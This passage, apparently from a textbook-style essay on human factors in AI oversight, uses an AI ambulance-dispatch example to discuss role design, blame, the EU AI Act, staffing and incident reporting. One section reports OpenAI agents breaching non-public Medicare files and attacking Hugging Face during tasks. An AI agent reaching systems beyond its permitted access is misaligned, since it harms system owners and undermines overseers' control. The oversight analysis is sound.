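|---|---|
| Detecting events | Make signals easy to identify and tell apart; arrange data so that patterns stand out |
| Making sense of them | Match the display to the world's complexity and uncertainty; show data beside past values, expectations and related facts |
| Adapting | Interrupt no more forcefully than necessary; defer to people; let people increase or reduce their own involvement |
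| Shifting perspective | Show the big picture and the details together; make it easy to move between views |
| Coordinating | Explain how the machine works in general; explain its present decision; show its mode and when that will change; make its next actions predictable; reveal when it is out of step with the world |

The last rule applies even when the machine cannot detect the problem. An AI that relies on ten-minute-old vehicle positions may still report high confidence, so the dispatcher's screen should show the age of each position beside the AI's estimate. Jalaeian and colleagues illustrate deference with the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

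The rule on involvement is demanding because it requires people to be able to do the job, if necessary, without full use of the automation. A night shift cut from five dispatchers to three would probably break this rule when calls surge.

The research team drew up a first set of requirements, or heuristics, from 120 articles. Eight practitioners used them to evaluate five designs, after which the researchers revised the set. Thirteen other practitioners, with one to 25 years' experience, then received training and evaluated two technologies each. They rated how well each technology followed each heuristic from 1 to 5, explained their ratings and commented on the wording. The researchers looked for common themes in the answers and revised the heuristics again.

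This process tested whether practitioners could understand and apply the rules, not whether designs that follow them lead to better decisions or fewer accidents. Jalaeian and colleagues say that evaluation in practice is still needed. Older research supports many of the rules, but it doesn't show that this set works better than an ordinary usability checklist.

### Whether to call the AI a teammate

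Jalaeian and colleagues want machines to be "team players" but also describe technology as a supportive tool that must follow people's directions. Researchers disagree about which description should guide design.

Supporters of the team model use it to derive design requirements. People expect a colleague, but not a tool, to tell them when it is running late, so a designer who thinks of the system as a colleague is more likely to provide for this. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes eight qualities of a good partner that Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson proposed, including knowing one's own limits, signalling possible problems and concentrating on what matters most. Most of these qualities would improve a dispatch system whether its makers called it a teammate or a tool.

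The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks calling AI a "teammate" does harm. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) explains that he wants designers to speak of "powerful tool-like appliances" instead. He argues that talk of teammates suggests shared goals and agency, which makes it unclear who is responsible, and that it encourages designers to imitate human sociability. He prefers the idea of a "supertool", which directs designers' attention to control, predictable results and clear responsibility.

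*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes a different model, based on the handlers of dogs used in war. The handler and the dog trust each other, but the handler is in charge and is responsible for the outcome. Handlers of an AI system would also help troubleshoot and repair it, so that they learn why it failed. The paper warns that the comparison is limited, because AI systems are not yet agents and handlers should not give them undue moral weight.

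*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which a total of 1,801 participants judged morally serious mistakes where responsibility was shared and unclear. They assigned more responsibility to a person who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another person. The proposed explanation is that people see the AI as constrained and therefore hold the human responsible. The studies compared human partners with AI partners, not the word "teammate" with the word "tool", so they don't test Shneiderman's claim directly. But they suggest that a dispatcher may receive more blame, not less, for a mistake shared with an AI. The paper calls this an "intriguing positive 'side-effect'", which seems too favourable if the dispatcher had no time to examine the AI's choice.

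Critics have a stronger argument about understanding. When a colleague replies "got it", a dispatcher can usually assume much about what he understood, because they have similar training and have worked similar night shifts. A language model can produce the same reply without that background. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) warns that opaque reasoning can hide a gradual drift away from what people intended. Someone who thinks of the AI as a teammate may be slower to check for this drift.

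The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* and *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* both favour collaboration between people and AI without treating machines as equivalent to humans. This middle position seems sensible, since the requirements for redirecting an ambulance would be the same under either name.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about directability. Critics could accept that a dispatcher and an AI should each be able to see and anticipate the other's actions, but still deny that they are equals in giving orders. Johnson's model makes the relationship symmetrical, although the parties' abilities may differ, whereas the heuristics require the machine to defer. The dispatch example falls between the two, because the AI's order directs the driver. The centre can keep that arrangement without calling the AI a teammate if the driver may refuse and a named dispatcher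 is responsible for the orders the AI sends.

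## Designing a human role with skill, authority and meaning

If the centre names a dispatcher as responsible for the AI's orders, everyone knows whom to ask after a mistake, but she is no better able to prevent one. Allocation determines her functions, and interdependence analysis determines the information and controls she needs. The centre still has to combine these into a job that one person can do, and can still do after years of working with the AI.

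### What the role must specify

A written specification can cover six points. The entries below illustrate them for a dispatcher who approves or replaces the AI's choices for life-threatening calls.

| Point | Entry for the dispatcher |
|---|---|
| Decisions owned | Which vehicle goes to a life-threatening call. The supervisor answers for the rule by which the AI handles minor calls. |
| Information received | The call notes, the age of each vehicle position and the vehicles that colleagues are holding, all before she decides |
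| Time available | 30 seconds per proposal without other tasks; a colleague takes the overflow |
| Power to refuse or stop | She can replace any proposal, or pause the AI in her district, without asking permission |
| Skills needed | Judging urgency from a call; knowing the district; assigning vehicles by hand |
| How she keeps them | Regular shifts without the AI; news of how her decisions turned out |

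The entries depend on each other. The power to refuse a proposal is of little use to someone who has no time to read it, and pausing the AI is dangerous if nobody can assign vehicles by hand any more. The centre should therefore check that the whole specification would work on a bad night.

*Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (Chirgwin, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, the Human Authority Index. It rates how clear people's decision rights are, whether they can sustain the mental demands and keep their expertise, and whether they feel in control and safe to speak up. Chirgwin points out that an operator may understand a situation accurately and still not know whether she is allowed to act. In an illustrative scenario, operators overseeing driverless mining trucks are unsure whether to step in or wait for the system to correct itself. In the improved version, the screen shows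 the reason for each automatic action and the operator's options, and managers promise not to blame anyone for intervening in good faith.

The 34 per cent rise in near-miss reports in the scenario is not evidence for the index, which nobody has yet validated. Combining the ratings into one score could let very clear decision rights offset an impossible workload, so the separate ratings are more useful to a designer than the total.

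### Designing the role before the interface

The skills entries are harder to honour than to write down. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) offer a method for addressing them before interface design begins. They argue that a good interface cannot fix a role that nobody could perform, such as supervising an AI that processes more data than a person can and uses a model the supervisor doesn't understand. Better AI makes supervision harder, because a strong language model makes subtle mistakes where a weak one invents obvious nonsense.

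The method draws on two older traditions. In sociotechnical job design, represented by Eberhard Ulich's textbook *Arbeitspsychologie*, analysts study working conditions and the design of people's tasks along with the performance of the whole system. The second tradition, complementary allocation, is the basis of KOMPASS, a method that Toni Waefler, Gudela Grote and two colleagues described in a 2003 handbook chapter. In complementary allocation, designers treat people and machines as different in kind and look for a combination in which each makes up for the other's weaknesses, whereas designers using the Fitts list compare them on the same abilities and pick the better one. Waefler also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

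A team of domain experts, human factors specialists and AI experts works through three steps and can return to an earlier one when a later one exposes a problem.

**Analysing the present task.** The team observes and interviews experienced staff to learn how they actually do the work. It divides the task into subtasks and records for each one the objective, what the person does, who else is involved, what the person needs to know and how they learned it. This includes tacit knowledge, which experts use but cannot fully put into words. The paper's example is a fictional heating and ventilation company that wants AI to help it prepare quotations. Its planners know how systems behave and which planning errors recur. They learned this by following installed systems over long periods, doing installation work themselves and having colleagues review their plans.

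For each subtask, the team lists AI functions that would support the person and, separately, functions that would replace her, so that it doesn't consider only replacement. It then describes what she would do in each case and rates the resulting role on two criteria.

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She rarely uses what the subtask requires | She uses it now and then, at irregular intervals | She uses it continuously and reinforces it regularly |
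| Learning | She gains little concrete experience | She gains experience and ideas but rarely tests them | She reflects on experience and can test improvements in practice |

If the role rates badly, the team changes the AI functions and tries again. At the heating company, one proposed AI would collect the project data and write the system requirements, leaving the planner to review them. She would then lose the background she needs to tell whether the requirements are right, and be less able to plan the system, which is the next subtask. For planning, the team instead chooses an arrangement based on Tim Miller's idea of "evaluative AI". The planner proposes a system and says how she expects it to perform, and the AI lists evidence for and against. She keeps using her knowledge and may learn from the evidence.

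**Designing the collaboration.** The team draws the interface only at this stage, as a storyboard with a frame for each subtask. It checks the storyboard against published guidelines for human-AI interaction and revises it in workshops.

The dispatch centre could use the same method to rate three designs for choosing a vehicle. These ratings are guesses that experienced dispatchers would have to correct.

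| Design | What the dispatcher does | Knowledge | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI sends its choice unless she vetoes it | Watches, and occasionally objects | Low | Low |
| The AI proposes and she approves | Checks a finished choice | Medium, if she really checks | Low |
| She names a vehicle and the AI lists evidence for and against | Chooses, then reconsiders | High | High, if she hears how the call turned out |

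The third design keeps her skills in use but takes longest, so it might be too slow during a surge. The centre could use it on quiet shifts and the second design on busy ones. Another risk is that the AI comments only on the vehicle she named, and a better one nearby goes unnoticed. The AI should therefore also tell her when another vehicle would arrive much sooner.

The heating example has a similar drawback. The company wanted AI partly because it had too many old quotations for anyone to use, yet in the final storyboard the planner analyses the project data without AI support. This protects her knowledge but leaves the original problem unsolved. A search tool that found similar past projects for her to read might have protected her knowledge better and made the old quotations easier to use.

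All the paper's examples are fictitious, and a real application could turn out quite differently. Zinsli and colleagues are still developing and evaluating the method in AI4REALNET, a European project on electricity, railway and air traffic control. They have not yet shown that two teams would give the same role the same rating, or that people in highly rated roles keep their skills longer. The first step starts from current practice, so it can carry over habits that analysts would question in a formative analysis.

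### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

There is little evidence about how an oversight role feels after months of real work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors oversaw an AI assistant that discussed exercises with 159 students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

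The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. They organised the results by SMART (stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable), a model of good work that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) had applied to oversight. The tutors had enough autonomy and found the workload manageable. The researchers found problems with the other three qualities, so in week 9 they introduced six changes, five to the interface and one to the assistant.

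| Problem | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation: the conversations were repetitive, and reviewing them felt "like a chore" | A filter that let tutors choose what to review | Tutors valued the choice but still found the task repetitive |
| Mastery: tutors could not see whether their comments had any effect, and had no agreed goal | Responses to their comments; one revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the comments | Seven tutors rated their mastery higher and one the same, but all eight still raised doubts about their impact |
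| Relatedness: tutors had little contact with students or each other through the task | A page for sharing conversations; messages to students | Tutors felt more of a community, but students were anonymous and could not reply |

In the questionnaires, however, all but one tutor rated the task as equally or less relational than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing conversations made the tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise gave them.

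No interface could have solved two of the problems. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' comments before letting them change what students saw, so the comments altered the assistant only once. A better screen could have reported that change sooner, but it could not have given the tutors continuing influence. There was also no agreed standard for the assistant's behaviour. One tutor noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. An interface can display a standard and show where tutors disagree, but someone in the organisation has to decide what the assistant should do.

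Tutors' lack of contact with students is partly a privacy problem. Faas and colleagues point out that designs that bring tutors closer to students also expose more of what individual students write.

One tutor complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Assigning fewer reviews would not have resolved that complaint. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which suggests a way to make oversight more rewarding. But Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn from an AI may come to judge it by ideas they got from it. The same caution applies to Zinsli's learning criterion, since a planner who learns from the AI's evidence may also pick up its errors.

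The study is better evidence about the problems than about the remedies. Eight people are too few for statistical tests, they had only about three weeks with the new features, and the researchers introduced all six changes together without a comparison group. The tutors also reviewed conversations afterwards, whereas a dispatcher works live and soon learns whether an ambulance arrived. But she may face the same problem as the tutors if she reports that the AI ranks chest pain too low and never hears back from the supplier. Her specification should state who answers such reports and name the person who sets the ranking standard, so that dispatchers don't correct the AI in conflicting ways.

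### Matching blame to control

The tutors had little influence over the assistant, but nobody was likely to prosecute them for its mistakes. In more dangerous work, a person with equally little influence may take the blame. In *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence*, Grote (2023) lists aligning control and accountability for AI outcomes as one of three tasks that human factors specialists should contribute to, meaning that people should answer for an outcome to the extent that they can control it.

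Another of Grote's three tasks is to counteract imbalances of power among those with a stake in AI. The two tasks are connected because the supplier and managers decide how much control a dispatcher gets, and they may also have the most say in who answers for the result. Feigh and Pritchett's check for a mismatch of responsibility and authority therefore has to extend beyond the control room. If the supplier chose the ranking rule and the finance director chose the fifteen-second veto, the specification should record both names beside the dispatcher's.

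*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because other readings misled them. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. Less than two weeks after it, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

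In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The stall warning, which signals that the wings are losing lift, stopped when the wings' angle to the airflow became extreme and sounded again whenever a pilot began to reduce it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of this type, though not on this aircraft, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

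Elish also explains how certification can shift blame to the operator. Under American standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The centre's veto design could have the same effect. Its log would record that the AI gave the dispatcher her fifteen seconds, but might not record that she was talking a caller through resuscitation the whole time.

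Operators don't always take the blame. Software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in the 1980s, and newspapers blamed the computer. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported the accidents. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, when few facts are available.

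Elish selected these cases to explain a concept, so they cannot show how often it happens. The paper deals with American perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Elish acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 made serious mistakes, but objects to accounts that blame the accidents on those mistakes alone. In the experiments described earlier, participants held a person more responsible when the partner was an AI, which is consistent with Elish's argument.

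The dispatch centre can prepare for such an accident by logging what the dispatcher's screen showed, how old the vehicle positions were, how many proposals were waiting and what else she was doing. The log would help an investigator judge fairly how much control she had. It would also put her under closer surveillance, so the centre should agree beforehand who may use it and for what.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

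European law will require part of this specification. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, the company that supplies it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

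Neither duty applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a week before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act. Its recitals list delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements among the reasons. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Emergency dispatch falls under essential services, so a centre in the EU should plan for the December 2027 date.

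| Point in the role specification | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions owned | Deployers assign oversight to particular people | Which decisions belong to whom |
| Information received | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | What they must see before each decision |
| Time available | No minimum | How long a person needs, especially in a surge |
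| Power to refuse or stop | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and halt the system in a safe state | Whether using this power will count against them |
| Skills needed | Competence and training; awareness of automation bias | Which skills, and at what standard |
| How they keep them | No explicit rule | Practice without the AI |

The Act is most definite about the human's power to refuse or stop the AI. *Recital 73*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. But stopping the AI leaves the centre in a safe state only if its dispatchers can still assign vehicles by hand, and the Act's articles do little to protect that skill.

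The wording on automation bias is also weak, since the system need only enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. In Volvo's test-track study, some drivers crashed even though they had been told about their car's limits. The Omnibus has softened a separate duty on training, so organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and need only take measures to support that understanding.

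IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether anyone has 30 free seconds or has assigned a vehicle by hand this year. The six-point specification would give the centre better evidence.

It is harder to say what "effectively" requires. Faas and colleagues, following a distinction by Baum and Laux, argue that a person who routinely approves every output is a step in the process and provides no oversight. Zinsli and colleagues go further and consider people unsuited to supervising AI or taking responsibility for its recommendations. Their claim seems too sweeping for a dispatcher who has just heard the patient's breathing and can compare it with the AI's ranking. It is more convincing for a dispatcher who sees only forty vehicle positions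 and a recommendation, because she might not be able to tell when to use the controls listed in Article 14, even if her employer provided them all.

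## What the organisation must know, decide and staff

Several entries in the dispatcher's role specification depend on people she may never meet. When she reports that the AI ranks chest pain too low, someone must read the report and someone must have the authority to correct the ranking. Someone must also schedule enough colleagues for her to have 30 seconds per proposal. An organisation does part of its cognitive work through arrangements such as records, procedures, handovers, escalation routes, ways of learning from incidents, and rules about who may decide what. Organisational cognition is a convenient name for this.

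### Where one observation has to go

An AI at an emergency dispatch centre ranks a woman with jaw pain and nausea below a man with a cut hand. The dispatcher knows that the woman's symptoms can be signs of a heart attack, so she reverses the order and sends an ambulance. Nobody else at the centre knows about the mistake yet, and the AI will probably repeat it.

The dispatcher first needs somewhere to write down her reason for overriding the AI's ranking. If the log showed only the override, a later reader would have to guess whether she had spotted an error or pressed the wrong key. The day shift will trust the ranking unless it hears about the problem, so the handover sheet could have a line for the AI's mistakes that night. One person must read the reports from all the shifts together. If three dispatchers each told a different supervisor about one odd ranking, none of the supervisors would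 have much reason to suspect a pattern.

The person who reads the reports may have the authority to make dispatchers check every call about jaw pain by hand, but only the supplier can change the model, so the centre needs a named contact there and an agreed response time. The manual check needs an end date, because it will waste time once the supplier has corrected the ranking. Someone should also search earlier calls for patients whom the AI ranked too low, and tell the dispatcher who reported the problem what happened as a result. The tutors who oversaw the university's learning assistant badly wanted that kind of feedback and did not get it.

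Someone with the authority to act has to be on duty whenever problems can occur. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* recommends naming an executive accountable for the risks from the organisation's own use of AI. At the dispatch centre, that executive could own the ranking standard, since the person accountable for it should also control it. But the executive won't be on duty overnight, so the night supervisor needs the power to suspend the AI for one type of call without asking anyone.

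Carayon, Hancock and colleagues (2015) warn in *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* that a long period without accidents does not make a workplace safe. The absence of accidents may be luck, or it may reflect how the organisation collects and classifies its data. If a centre's incident log has no reports about its AI, managers should find out whether dispatchers have stopped filing them before taking this as good news.

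### How slowly news of the Medicare breach travelled

In one case in 2026, such news took almost three months to reach the Australian government. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into non-public files on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

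Emails and text messages later tabled in parliament allow the delay to be divided into parts. The table uses Australian dates, mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Dates | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | The agent had reached the files, but neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed. |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had documented the breach but not yet told the government. |
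| 10 to 15 September | 5 | OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, and staff confirmed the vulnerability. |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials. |

More than half of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It had started the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Learning from incidents should work this way, but without the July attack the breach might have stayed unknown for much longer. The government's systems did not detect the breach either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

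OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's effort and made OpenAI somewhat less credible. But the company could have sent a short provisional warning in August and the details later.

When OpenAI did write, it used a mailbox for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later in their "daily sweep". They began to check the report on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate the same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Staff apparently handled the email like a stranger's tip, which they would naturally verify before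 bothering senior people. But the sender was describing what its own system had done. The agency could require staff to send such admissions to a duty officer at once, before anyone has verified them.

The lengths of the intervals matter when choosing a remedy. Even if Services Australia had read and forwarded the email within minutes, this would have saved only nine of the 92 days. A legal deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened the 29 days, but not the first 54. To shorten those, AI companies would have to monitor their agents' activity as it happens, and website owners would have to watch for intrusions.

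On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no duty and set no starting date, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* presents immediate reporting as settled policy. Legislation may follow in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies which report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This could matter as much as the deadline, because a company that fears punishment has a reason to delay its report while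 it keeps checking the facts.

The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public still has no official explanation of why government systems missed the agent. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) describes an earlier audit that found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The audit's main criticisms concerned recovery from a major attack, so it doesn't establish that the same weaknesses slowed the handling of OpenAI's email.

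The dispatch centre can set time limits for passing on unconfirmed reports as well as confirmed ones. For example, a dispatcher who suspects the AI is losing track of vehicles might have to tell the supervisor immediately. The supervisor might then have to tell the on-call manager within 15 minutes, and the manager might have to tell the supplier within an hour. Each would say what remains uncertain. The centre should test this reporting chain by sending a practice report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

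### Macroergonomics and the SEIPS model

Better mail handling would have addressed only part of the Medicare delay, which also involved a company's priorities, an agency's working week and the lack of a legal deadline. Macroergonomics is the branch of human factors that deals with this wider setting. Its practitioners design the organisation of work along with the technology, and look beyond the workplace to laws, suppliers and the labour market.

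The approach draws on sociotechnical systems theory, which researchers at London's Tavistock Institute developed in the 1940s and 1950s. *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (Xu and Gao, 2024) recounts how Trist and Bamforth studied British coal mines where the arrival of power machinery had disrupted the miners' social arrangements and morale. They concluded that designers should improve the social and technical sides of work together, a principle called joint optimisation, because perfecting one alone makes the whole perform worse.

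A macroergonomist at the dispatch centre would look at matters that an interface designer might never see, such as how managers reward dispatchers. Suppose managers rank dispatchers for bonuses by how quickly they clear the AI's proposals. Dispatchers who stop to check will then rank lower, however well the centre has trained them about automation bias. Changing the bonus scheme might improve checking more than changing the screen. Xu and Gao also describe a proposal by Herrmann and colleagues to keep "the organization in the loop", under which a project specifies the organisational practices that its AI needs to succeed.

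The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) is a model developed for healthcare that can be used to examine a particular piece of work. It builds on a work-system model, summarised by Carayon and colleagues, with five elements: the individual, the tasks, the tools and technologies, the physical environment, and the organisation. SEIPS links this work system to care processes, and those processes to outcomes for patients, staff and the organisation. A designer who changes one element has to consider the effect on the other four.

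If the centre cuts its night shift from five dispatchers to three, the change begins in the organisation. Individual dispatchers get more tired and have less chance to ask an experienced colleague. Their tasks grow because each covers a larger area, and their tools must show that whole area on one screen. The physical environment also affects them, since three people spread around a room built for five may no longer overhear each other. The designer then traces how these changes affect the patient, who may wait longer on the line while the only dispatcher not on a call is on a break.

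Neither approach includes a scale for rating how serious each effect is. Two designers could fill in all five elements and still disagree about whether three dispatchers are enough. Carayon and colleagues recommend involving workers in the design, and cite research in which this improved workers' satisfaction and acceptance of change. Dispatchers are also likely to know things that don't appear in any job description, such as who actually covers the radio when the supervisor fetches food.

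### How many people the flagged decisions need

Part of the argument about the night shift is arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI makes routine assignments itself and flags doubtful ones for a dispatcher. Each flagged case takes the dispatcher 90 seconds, compared with 30 for an ordinary proposal, because it is harder. At 60 flags an hour, the work takes 60 × 90 = 5,400 seconds. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the flags would fully occupy 1.5 dispatchers.

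Nobody can spend every second of a shift on decisions. If the centre wants its dispatchers to spend at most 70 per cent of their time on flags, it needs 1.5 ÷ 0.7 = 2.14 people, which rounds up to three. At 120 flags an hour, the work would occupy three people full time, so the centre needs 3 ÷ 0.7 = 4.29 people, which rounds up to five.

The 70 per cent ceiling is an assumption, and the centre should replace it with a figure from its own trials. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why the ceiling must be below 100 per cent. The next table uses the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres. It assumes that flags arrive at random, that the time each takes varies widely around the average, and that any free dispatcher can take the next one.

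| Flags per hour | Dispatchers | Share of time busy | Average wait before someone looks at a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 75% | 116 seconds |
| 60 | 3 | 50% | 14 seconds |
| 120 | 4 | 75% | 46 seconds |
| 120 | 5 | 60% | 11 seconds |

Two dispatchers have enough hours for 60 flags, but each flag would wait almost two minutes on average, a delay that could be fatal in a cardiac arrest. A third dispatcher reduces the wait to 14 seconds. In the table, four dispatchers with 120 flags are exactly as busy as two with 60, but the flags wait less than half as long because someone in a larger group is more likely to be free. A small night shift therefore needs a lower ceiling than a large day shift.

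These sums leave out several things. Flags come in bursts, as when a motorway crash produces a dozen within a minute. A dispatcher interrupted by the radio may have to reread the case from the beginning. People take breaks, and they slow down towards the end of a night. The sums also assume that these dispatchers only handle flags, although somebody has to talk to the crews. Staffing three posts around the clock takes 504 hours a week, or 14 people working 36 hours each, before the centre allows for holidays, illness, training and practice without the AI.

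Managers can easily make a smaller shift look sufficient by raising the level of doubt at which the AI flags a case. This reduces the number of flags, but more doubtful decisions then go through without human review. The centre should therefore set the threshold and the staffing together, and the same person should be responsible for both.

### What people in healthcare worry about

In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) found similar concerns about thresholds in English healthcare. One manager described turning an AI's estimate of likelihood into a yes or no as "a binary decision of convenience". Between August 2019 and August 2021, Macrae interviewed 35 people who worked on healthcare AI: 17 regulators and standard-setters, seven technology developers, six clinicians, three healthcare managers and two other experts, one of whom represented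 patients. He interviewed five of the regulators and standard-setters twice, for a total of 40 interviews.

He analysed the interviews with SOTEC, a framework that sorts risks by their source: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with knowledge) or cultural. He had derived it from 48 public reports on the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person in Arizona. The healthcare study lists five patterns of risk under each source and pairs each pattern with a form of resilience. The table shows one pair from each source.

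| Source | Risk | Form of resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Failure cascades: hospitals reorganise care around an AI, so its breakdown spreads to everything that follows | Give the AI narrow functions that staff can audit, and contain its failures |
| Organisational | Supervisory degradation: clinicians have to supervise the AI without adequate support | Train them in supervision and let them override the AI |
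| Technological | Hazard masking: the AI is confident but wrong, or reports nothing abnormal because it cannot detect the problem | Make the AI's limits visible in its output |
| Epistemic | Learning lag: the AI changes faster than anyone can study the effects | Match the pace of change to the capacity to learn from it |
| Cultural | Presumptive reliability: people assume that existing checks will catch the AI's errors | Assume that people and AI will both miss things, and plan for it |

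Learning lag describes the Medicare case well, since OpenAI had carried out billions of runs before its staff examined what had happened in them. Participants disagreed about presumptive reliability. One developer thought the risks "quite minimal" because nobody would deploy AI without supervision. Clinicians replied, in effect, that some areas of medicine have no dependable process for finding errors, with or without AI. The regulators were more concerned that a product could pass its tests and be approved without anyone checking how a particular hospital would fit it into its work.

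Some suggestions are specific enough for the dispatch centre to estimate the staff time they would need. A clinician proposed that hospitals keep auditing 10 per cent of the images that an AI reads. If the centre's AI made 2,000 unflagged assignments a day, auditing 10 per cent of them would mean 200 reviews. At 90 seconds each, they would take five hours a day, which the centre has to include in its staffing estimate. Others suggested first running a new AI in the background, as a "ghost" reader whose results don't affect patients. The centre could do this for a month and compare the AI's choices with the dispatchers' before letting it send anything.

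The study is a good source of questions, but it can't establish how often any of these failures occurs. Macrae started the analysis with SOTEC's categories, so the interviews were likely to fit them, although he added two patterns of risk and revised two others. Half of the participants came from regulation or national governance. The forms of resilience correspond so closely to the risks that some merely describe the absence of the problem, and Macrae did not test whether adopting them prevents harm. The interviews ended before hospitals had much experience with large language models.

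### Organisational readiness levels

A supplier may have tested its AI thoroughly and still deliver it to a centre that has no escalation route and too few people at night. NASA's technology readiness levels describe only how mature the technology is. The organisational scale that Boy proposes beside them has ten levels, which fall into these groups:

- Levels 0 to 2: the team explores possible ways of organising the work, chooses among them and begins to try the principle in a virtual environment.
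- Levels 3 and 4: it builds a virtual prototype of the organisation, runs the first simulations with people in them, and tests the concept in concrete scenarios.
- Level 5: it assesses how well the organisation shares authority, which covers responsibility, accountability and control, as well as trust, collaboration and coordination.
- Levels 6 and 7: it tests real cases in a wider variety of situations, then integrates the parts with regard to safety, efficiency and comfort.
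- Levels 8 and 9: staff give feedback on whether the organisation is ready for a real site, and after approval the people and machines start work there.

Boy calls the scale "a first cut" and gives no evidence that two assessors would place the same centre at the same level, or that centres at higher levels have fewer accidents. Assessors could disagree about level 5, for example, because it sets no standard for how well people must share authority. The scale also stops at deployment, although a centre can become less ready afterwards if experienced dispatchers leave or the supplier changes the AI.

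Its order of steps is still useful to a centre that buys a finished product, because the centre may be tempted to start at level 8. The centre could write level 5 into its HSI plan as a condition for any live trial. To meet that condition, it would have to show in a simulated night shift that the supervisor can suspend the AI for one type of call, that the dispatchers can cover those calls by hand, and that the on-call manager receives the report within 15 minutes.

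## Tools, displays and surroundings that carry part of the work

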